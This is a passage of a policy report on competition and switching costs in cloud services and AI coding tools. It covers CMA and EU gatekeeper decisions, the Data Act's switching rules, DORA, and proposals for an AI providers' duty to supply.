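The group that ran the investigation did not order any remedies, but recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. This designation, under a newer British law, lets the CMA write rules of conduct for a particular company. The group preferred it because officials can adjust the rules as the market changes, whereas a badly designed one-off order is hard to correct.

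The board did not open that investigation. On March 31, 2026, the CMA announced that Amazon and Microsoft would take steps to lower egress fees and make their services work better with those of rivals. It said it would review progress after six months. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly to address the licensing problem. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

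The CMA published its review on October 16. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider and had connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google. They had also begun taking requests for better links between services and offering AI tools that help with a move. The CMA now wants customers to be able to manage logins across several clouds and move their systems between providers more easily. It plans another update in spring 2027, and a full cloud investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

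These are real concessions, and the CMA obtained them faster than it could have through a formal investigation, within months. But they are changes in what the companies offer, and it is too early to know whether more than 1% of customers will now switch each year. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and argue that regulators should concentrate on the bundles of products that large cloud companies sell.

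The CMA is still looking into both problems. In November it asked developers how they manage logins and how they use Kubernetes, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in standard packages, so the same program can in principle run on any cloud.

In its separate investigation, the CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, server software and databases. It would examine early on the licences Microsoft sells to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a February 13, 2027 deadline for the final ruling.

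### Gatekeepers in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law normally identifies them by size, using thresholds that include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly serve businesses, and neither AWS nor Microsoft's Azure met the thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company after an investigation, and it opened one into each service in November 2025.

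On June 25, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be designated as gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites the companies' large and settled customer bases, high switching costs, and investments that seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors. The Commission also called their AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large part of that new demand.

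Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's revenue from selling access to AI models was rising but still small. Both assessments could be right, since the use of coding agents grew enormously between them and the CMA had predicted that AI would matter more over time. The CMA published its reasoning at length, but the Commission's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check how decisive AI has become.

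The Commission confirmed the designations on December 8, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services* reports. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Amazon said it would appeal the decision, calling it "wrong on the facts and the law". Microsoft again complained about Google, accusing the Commission of "ignoring the growing power" of its rival.

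Gatekeepers must make their services work with those of competitors and avoid certain practices that lock customers in. They risk fines of up to 10% of their turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026). It is uncertain how much these rules will help cloud customers, because lawmakers wrote most of the duties with consumer platforms such as app stores and search engines in mind. The Commission acknowledged this by opening a third investigation, into whether the existing duties suit cloud services.

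### Comparing the barriers

The supply of AI models is probably more concentrated than the cloud market, but suppliers' positions change much faster. The table shows the CMA's figures beside Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending on AI. The range for cloud concentration comes from the CMA's ranges for market shares.

| | Cloud services | AI models and coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | About 1,800 to 3,400 for infrastructure, 2024 | About 4,100 for model APIs, September 2026 |
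| Google's position | 5–10% in 2024, after growing since 2020 | Fell from 21% to 9% of API spending in a year |
| Growth in spending | Nearly 30% a year | About 24-fold in a year for Claude Code and Codex |
| Customers who switch in a year | Under 1% | No published count |

Stored data ties customers to a cloud much more than to a coding tool. A software project's code and history often take up less than a gigabyte, and moving a gigabyte would cost 9 cents at the price in the earlier example. The repository usually sits with a separate company such as GitHub, and developers keep full copies on their own machines. Losing the stored context of a long session costs around a dollar at most on the earlier figures. Companies that build their own agents have more to move, such as logs of past work and search indexes. An index made with one company's model generally does not work with another's,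 so a company that switches models would have to rebuild it.

Technical differences also matter less for coding agents than for clouds. To leave a cloud, a company may have to rewrite software while customers are using it, and a mistake could take down an online shop's checkout. If the shop's developers change coding agents, the live site keeps running, and they can try both tools side by side for a few weeks. Prompts and tests fitted to one model still take work to adapt, but models from every provider take in text and return text.

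The CMA's interest in logins and Kubernetes is relevant to agents, however. A team that changes provider has to set up its agents' permissions again, just as it would its logins in a new cloud. Kubernetes has existed since 2014 and all three big cloud companies support it, yet the CMA is still asking developers how well it lets them move. That is a reason to be cautious about the shared formats for instructions, skills and tool connections. These formats help, but suppliers can still compete by adding features that work only in their own products.

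Staff skills are a smaller barrier to changing coding tools than to changing cloud providers. An engineer may spend years learning one company's cloud services, whereas a developer gives any coding agent instructions in plain English. The skill most at risk is programming. A team that lost it could still move from Claude Code to Codex, but might be unable to work without either tool.

Discounts for committed spending could matter more for coding tools than they do in the cloud. Suppose the team of 100 developers uses $240,000 of a provider's services a year at list prices, but pays $216,000 because it gets a 10% discount for committing to the full amount. If it moved a fifth of its work, worth $48,000 at list prices, to a second provider, it would lose the discount and pay the first provider $192,000 for the rest. The team would save money only if the second provider charged less than $24,000,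 half the first provider's list price. To win all of the team's work, the second provider would need to undercut the list price by just over 10%. Such a discount therefore does more to discourage a team from splitting its work between providers than from switching entirely.

The CMA's conclusion that rivals can profitably compete against these agreements would probably hold for companies that host open-weight models, which cost on average less than a fifth as much as closed models. It would be much less likely to hold for a harness company that resells Claude or GPT and pays close to list price for them.

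Microsoft's licences are the closest parallel to the way AI companies sell coding tools. Cursor buys Claude by the token from Anthropic, whose Claude Code subscriptions can undercut it, much as Amazon buys Windows Server from Microsoft, which also sells Azure. But the CMA's case against Microsoft also rested on its finding that customers were unable or unwilling to give up Microsoft's software, and Microsoft has held that position for decades. Cursor's customers could choose among models from several companies. The same case against an AI provider would require its model to stay well ahead of rivals for years.

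Microsoft's position in programming tools is a separate concern. The CMA's licensing findings covered Visual Studio, Microsoft's main program for writing software, and the company also owns GitHub and sells GitHub Copilot. If it discounted Copilot for companies that already paid for its other software, a rival with a better coding agent would have to beat the price of the whole package. Such a discount would resemble the bundling Hogg and Bulla worry about in the cloud, and neither portable instruction files nor free data transfers would prevent it.

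The biggest difference between the cloud and AI coding tools is how quickly models are replaced. A cloud customer can run the same database for ten years without reconsidering its supplier. A software team gets a new model every few months even if it stays with its provider, and can test a rival's at the same time. This gives providers regular chances to win customers from each other. As growth slows and models improve less between releases, those chances should become rarer, and coding tools could resemble the cloud more closely.

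The CMA found that new cloud providers had to make huge investments in data centres, which they could not recover if they failed. Training a leading AI model requires a similar investment. Open-weight models make entry easier because companies can host them without training their own. Hosts still need data centres, which favours companies that already own them.

### Buying models through a cloud company

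Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models through their clouds, so the cloud and model markets overlap. Suppose a company has committed to spend $1 million with Amazon this year but expects to use only $900,000 of its services. It owes the remaining $100,000 anyway. If Claude counts towards the commitment, the company can use $100,000 worth of Claude through Amazon at no extra cost, while buying it from Anthropic would cost another $100,000. Anthropic still gets the customer, but through Amazon. An independent host of open-weight models would lose the sale unless it too sold through Amazon.

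AI companies depend on cloud companies as well. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the AI companies had agreed to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the arrangements could make it costlier for AI companies to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. The study did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The CMA examined the same three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none qualified for review as a merger.

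A bank that buys Claude through Amazon would probably find it easier to leave Anthropic than to leave Amazon. It can change models fairly easily because its seller stays the same. If it moves to Google's cloud, it can keep Claude and most of its prompts, but it has to rebuild the permissions and connections around them, move its data and negotiate a new contract.

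## Portability, interoperability and continuity of supply

A customer can have three kinds of protection against dependence on a provider. Portability is the ability to take data, settings and work to another supplier. Interoperability is the ability of products from different suppliers to work together. Continuity of supply is protection against the supplier ending or restricting the service. A law or contract that secures one may do nothing for the other two.

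Suppose the online shop's developers use Cursor with OpenAI's models. Their code is on GitHub and their instructions are plain text, so they could move every file to another harness in an afternoon. That portability would not have kept OpenAI's models in Cursor if OpenAI had gone through with its cut-off in November 2026. Cursor is also interoperable, because it works with several companies' models. But if it kept the shop's cloud sessions in a format no other product could read, the team would still lose them on leaving. A team could also have continuity of supply without portability or interoperability, for example through a five-year contract with a provider whose tool runs only that provider's model and exports nothing.

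European law has gone furthest on portability. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply on September 12, 2025, has a chapter on switching between cloud services, and some coding tools probably fall under that chapter.

### Whether the Data Act covers coding tools

The switching chapter applies to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand network access to shared computing resources that they can configure and scale with little involvement from the provider. The provider can be based anywhere if it serves customers in the EU. The law lists "software development tools" among these resources. But the EU adopted it in 2023, before coding agents were in common use, so regulators and courts have to work out whether it covers them.

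The European Commission's non-binding *FAQ Data Act* (2026) applies the chapter to any software sold as an online service that has all the features in the definition. It excludes customers who merely use a function the service makes possible, such as listening to music. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes the same view in *data processing service*. The Dutch regulator, ACM, published draft guidance in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*, reports that the draft requires a customer to use the service precisely for its access to shared computing capacity. But if only one part of the definition is in doubt, ACM would interpret that part broadly.

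Gauci applies these tests to AI models in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*. A model API that charges businesses by the token is hard to exclude, because the customer is in effect buying computing power. The case for including models sold through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud is even clearer. An ordinary chatbot is more like the music service, because its user is paying for answers. Business accounts that let customers manage users, set data retention rules and run their own tuned models fall in between.

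On this reasoning, the chapter probably covers Cursor's purchases from OpenAI's API and a bank's use of Claude through Amazon. It probably also covers an agent such as Devin if the customer can configure the cloud computer it works on. A developer with a monthly Claude Code subscription has a weaker claim, since the harness runs on the developer's own machine and the provider could argue that it sells finished code. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, lawyers still dispute whether the test should consider the underlying infrastructure or what the customer receives. The answer may determine whether the rules apply to many resellers and online software companies.

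### What a departing customer can demand

The law sets limits on each stage of a switch.

| Stage | Length | If the customer gives notice on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | Ends by May 1 |
| Transition, with the service still running | Normally at most 30 days | Ends by May 31 |
| Time to collect any remaining data | At least 30 days | Ends on June 30 or later |

The provider can extend the transition to up to seven months, but only if it can justify why a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible. The customer can also extend it once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate. During the transition, the provider must give reasonable help, protect the data and keep the service running. Most coding teams could move faster than this. The guarantee of continued service matters more to a company that has built a model into a product that cannot stop running.

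The customer can export its inputs and outputs, along with the metadata generated by its use of the service. It can also take "digital assets" that it has an independent right to use, such as applications, settings and access rules. For a coding tool, the exports should include prompts, answers, session histories and permission settings. Providers can withhold their trade secrets, so a team could not demand a model's weights and probably could not demand its prompt cache. If the team had tuned a model, the provider would have to return the examples the team supplied but could probably keep the adjusted weights.

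Providers of online software must also offer open interfaces free of charge and export data in a common machine-readable format. If the Commission lists a standard for their type of service in a planned central repository, they will have at least 12 months to support it. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, have to help customers reach comparable functionality at the new supplier, and even they do not have to rebuild the customer's service there. The Data Act therefore does little to help customers adapt their prompts and tests to a new AI model, which is one of the hardest parts of switching.

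Since January 2024, cloud providers in the EU have been allowed to charge customers no more for switching than the switch costs the provider. From January 12, 2027, they cannot charge for switching at all. That date had not changed as of December 4, 2026, according to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026). A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them. The ban will save a coding team very little, because its files are small.

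Customers can still face the larger costs of leaving. Providers can charge their ordinary fees until the contract ends, and the law's introductory text allows for proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. If the team of 100 developers leaves halfway through its $240,000 commitment, the provider may still ask for some or all of the remaining $120,000. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early at all, or can only require the provider to transfer the customer's data.

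### Proposed changes and early enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), the June text from the Council, which represents national governments, would exempt some contracts signed by September 12, 2025, from most of the switching rules. The exemption would cover services that the provider has largely adapted to a single customer and services from smaller providers. The Council would also put the right to charge early termination penalties in the main text of the law.

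Two parliamentary committees want to delete both exemptions, partly because they worry that providers could relabel standard products as custom-made. In its draft opinion, the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) argues that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights and leave customers with different rules for different contracts. Parliament is unlikely to settle its position before early 2027, so the ban on switching charges will probably begin first.

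The exemptions would affect few coding contracts, because spending has grown so fast that most of it now falls under newer agreements. The clause on termination penalties matters more, because it would strengthen the legal basis for the long commitments that large companies sign.

Companies first complied mainly by changing their prices and contracts. Techzine (2025) reported that big technology companies were already scrapping data transfer fees when the law took effect. Many large cloud companies had also published standard additions to their contracts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but customers' awareness was patchy and regulators showed no immediate sign of preparing to enforce the rules.

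Regulators have since gained enforcement powers. Germany's enforcement law took effect on May 30, 2026, and made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible. In the Netherlands, the ACM planned to spend 2026 talking with the cloud industry about barriers to switching. The ACM's draft guidance includes a checklist of 28 questions for contracts, but Rijo notes that the examples are fictional and do not indicate enforcement priorities. There seem to be no public fines for breaking the switching rules and no published count of customers who have used those rules.

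### What gatekeeper status adds

The Digital Markets Act puts stricter duties on companies whose services the Commission designates as gatekeepers. A cloud company with a designated service cannot make customers sign up for another of its designated services to use its cloud, or hinder users who want to switch between the software and services they reach through it. It must give customers free and continuous access to the data their use generates, and its conditions for ending a contract must be proportionate. It also cannot compete with companies that sell through its platform by using their private data. Amazon, for example, could not use such data about Anthropic's sales on AWS to help its own Nova models compete.

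These duties would make it easier for a bank that buys Claude through Amazon to choose another model or move its data. They would not make Amazon sell every model, because the act's rule on fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. A cloud company's gatekeeper status also puts no duties on Anthropic or OpenAI when they sell directly.

SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the* (2026) reports that the ACM is helping the Commission investigate whether the existing duties suit cloud services. The Commission called meetings for July on interoperability, prices and contract terms and plans to publish its conclusions by May 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons.

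### When the provider leaves

The day after OpenAI gave Cursor notice, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Europe's switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those the provider drops. The Data Act's introductory text calls switching "a customer-driven operation". Customers who leave are entitled to a transition period during which the service keeps running. Windsurf, which Anthropic dropped, got less than five days, and Cursor got 76 days only because its contract provided for them.

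A customer in Windsurf's position could try to use the switching rules anyway, by asking to switch as soon as it heard that the provider was about to stop and arguing that the contract had to stay in force during the transition. The law does not settle whether this would override the provider's right to end the contract. A court might hesitate to accept the argument, because the customer can extend the transition for as long as it considers appropriate and so could bind the provider almost indefinitely.

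Since 2020, the EU has required online marketplaces and app stores to give a seller 30 days' notice, with reasons, before closing its account, except in cases such as a legal order or repeated violations. The rule protects businesses that reach consumers through the platform, so it would not cover a harness company that buys a model to build into its product. The proposed Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation that contains the rule, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, although the legal affairs committee wants to keep safeguards against unfair suspension.

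The Data Act requires cloud companies to guard against foreign governments' demands for non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with European law. It has no equivalent requirement for government orders to stop a service, such as the US order of June 2026.

### Notice periods in contracts

The simplest protection is a clause requiring the provider to give notice before it stops supply. In the earlier example, 30 days' notice saves a team of 100 developers $500,000. Cursor's longer notice period also gave it time to negotiate a new agreement, but did not entitle it to models released in the meantime, such as Astra.

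A notice clause would have given customers almost no protection against the June order, because a contract cannot oblige a provider to commit a crime. Such a clause costs nothing upfront, but the provider may want a higher price or a longer commitment in return. Customers on standard monthly terms usually cannot negotiate. The Commission's planned model clauses for cloud contracts, which cover termination and business continuity, could help smaller customers, though nobody has to use them.

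A harness company's customers also need protection in their own contracts with it. OpenAI owed its notice to Cursor, not to the teams that used Cursor. A team's contract with Cursor would need to require Cursor to pass on any warning promptly, or let the team leave without penalty if an important model becomes unavailable.

Providers will usually insist on a right to suspend a customer immediately for misuse or a security threat. That is reasonable, but a broad exception can make the notice period nearly useless, because a provider that wants to drop a customer that competes with it can often find a security reason.

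### Rules for suppliers to banks

Banks in the EU already have something close to a right to continuity. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, a bank must have an exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The contract must also include an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves. This should help the bank whichever side ends the contract. A coding agent that maintains a payment system probably supports a critical function, while one that writes internal reports probably does not.

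DORA also lets EU financial supervisors oversee the suppliers on which the whole sector depends. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models. They can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. In Britain, the Treasury can similarly designate critical suppliers, which must then plan for an orderly end to their services. The British rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

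If a provider chose to cut off a bank, DORA's transition period would give the bank much the same benefit as a negotiated notice clause, and a regulator would make sure that the clause exists. Neither regime could make an American provider defy an American order. A tested exit plan would still have helped in June, because the bank would have known which model to use next and already had it approved.

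Banks and their suppliers both bear the cost of audits, documents and negotiation. Large cloud companies can spread it over many customers, but a small AI company may decide that banks are not worth the trouble, which would leave banks with fewer suppliers. Supervisors can also interrupt supply themselves by requiring banks, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a supplier that does not address serious risks. The rules cover only finance, so they do not protect hospitals or software companies.

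### A second supplier kept ready

In the earlier example, a team that regularly uses a second tool can switch for $30,000 instead of $120,000. Because its security reviewers have already approved the second supplier, it also avoids most of the 30 days of reduced work. An overnight cut-off would then cost about $30,000 instead of $620,000. Subscriptions to the second tool for ten developers, at $200 a month each, cost $24,000 a year. On these figures, the backup pays for itself if the chance of a sudden cut-off is above about 4% a year.

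That is probably more than the risk to an ordinary domestic customer, since there is no well-known case of a provider suddenly dropping one. It may well be less than the risk to a harness company whose provider sells a rival tool. A second supplier also helps ordinary customers during outages and in price negotiations. But splitting their spending may cost them a volume discount, and an unused backup soon stops working as its prompts and permissions fall out of date.

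The June order would have done little harm to a team with an OpenAI account, because it covered only two of Anthropic's models. That backup would fail if an order covered every leading American provider. A foreign team would then need a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and might have to accept a weaker model.

Backups are also less reliable when everyone needs them at once. Anthropic receives about 55% of business spending on model APIs. If it stopped serving customers altogether, the other providers would have to more than double their output to replace it, assuming spending roughly tracks the amount of work. They would probably serve their largest existing customers first. A team can reduce this risk by paying for reserved capacity, but that costs far more than a few spare subscriptions.

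### Open-weight models run in-house

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using it without anyone's permission. A model provider could not have cut off such a team the way Anthropic cut off Windsurf, and the June order would not have affected it.

Keeping such a model running all year is expensive. Suppose a server that can run a leading open-weight model rents for $20 an hour and the team needs two. They would cost about $350,000 a year, compared with $240,000 for the team's existing subscriptions. A cheaper plan is to download the weights, rehearse the setup and rent the servers only in an emergency. Renting them for thirty days would cost about $29,000. But the team would have to find spare servers at a time when other customers might also want them, and the company renting them out might be American. A bank that wants to be independent of American cloud companies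 has to buy the hardware in advance.

For ordinary programming, using a model about three months behind the best closed ones is a modest loss, much smaller than losing half a team's output. But some organisations cannot approve the leading open-weight models, and teams that use these models have to notice and fix security problems themselves.

A more basic objection is that open weights, which give customers the most complete continuity of supply, also prevent anyone from withdrawing a dangerous model. If researchers find that an open-weight model helps attackers break into hospitals, its maker can publish a safer version, but the attackers can keep using the old one.

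### A duty to supply, and the problem of unsafe models

Lawmakers could require large AI providers to serve any customer on fair and non-discriminatory terms, much as many countries require electricity networks to connect anyone who applies. This would go further than competition law, under which a customer must prove dominance and harm, often years after the provider cuts it off. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have dropped Windsurf because a competitor planned to buy it, and OpenAI could not have kept Astra out of Cursor while selling it to similar companies.

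A duty like this would be hard to administer. Anthropic said it was short of computing power when it dropped Windsurf, so a regulator would have to allocate scarce capacity as well as decide on a fair price. Providers would also object to supplying companies that might use a model's answers to train a competing one, and they might invest less in models if they had to share them with rivals.

A duty under European law would also be hard to enforce against an American order. The EU has a similar regulation, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a German court could annul such a termination, unless annulment would expose the company to disproportionate losses.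 The EU regulation covers only listed American laws and binds people and companies based in the EU. An American provider ordered to stop serving Europe would face criminal penalties at home if it refused, and would almost certainly obey.

The most serious objection is that a duty to supply could stop a provider from withdrawing an unsafe model. If the law required 30 days' notice, a model that had begun helping people attack hospitals would stay on sale for another month. The duty would need a safety exception. But OpenAI gave safety as one reason for withholding Astra from Cursor, and a loosely worded exception would let a provider drop a competitor on the same grounds.

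One way to limit abuse is to require any provider that calls a model too dangerous to supply to others to withdraw it from its own products as well. Anthropic would have met this requirement in June, when it disabled Fable 5 for everyone. OpenAI's plan to remove GPT-5.6 from Cursor would have failed it, because OpenAI kept selling the model and using it in Codex.

The test does not work when the danger comes from a particular customer, such as one that lets criminals use its account. The provider then has to be able to cut off that customer alone, and quickly. A regulator could review the evidence within days and order the provider to restore service if the cutoff was not justified. In the meantime an innocent team of 100 developers would lose about $17,000 of work a day, so the provider might have to compensate customers it wrongly cut off. But if the compensation is too high, providers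 will hesitate to act on real threats.

Lawmakers could also apply the duty to the service instead of the model version. The provider would have to keep some suitable model available but could withdraw any particular one immediately. Anthropic would have met this duty in June, because it kept Opus 4.8 available. The duty would conflict with safety only if a flaw affected every model the provider sells. The provider would then have to be free to shut them all down, and its customers could keep working only if they had another supplier or a model of their own.
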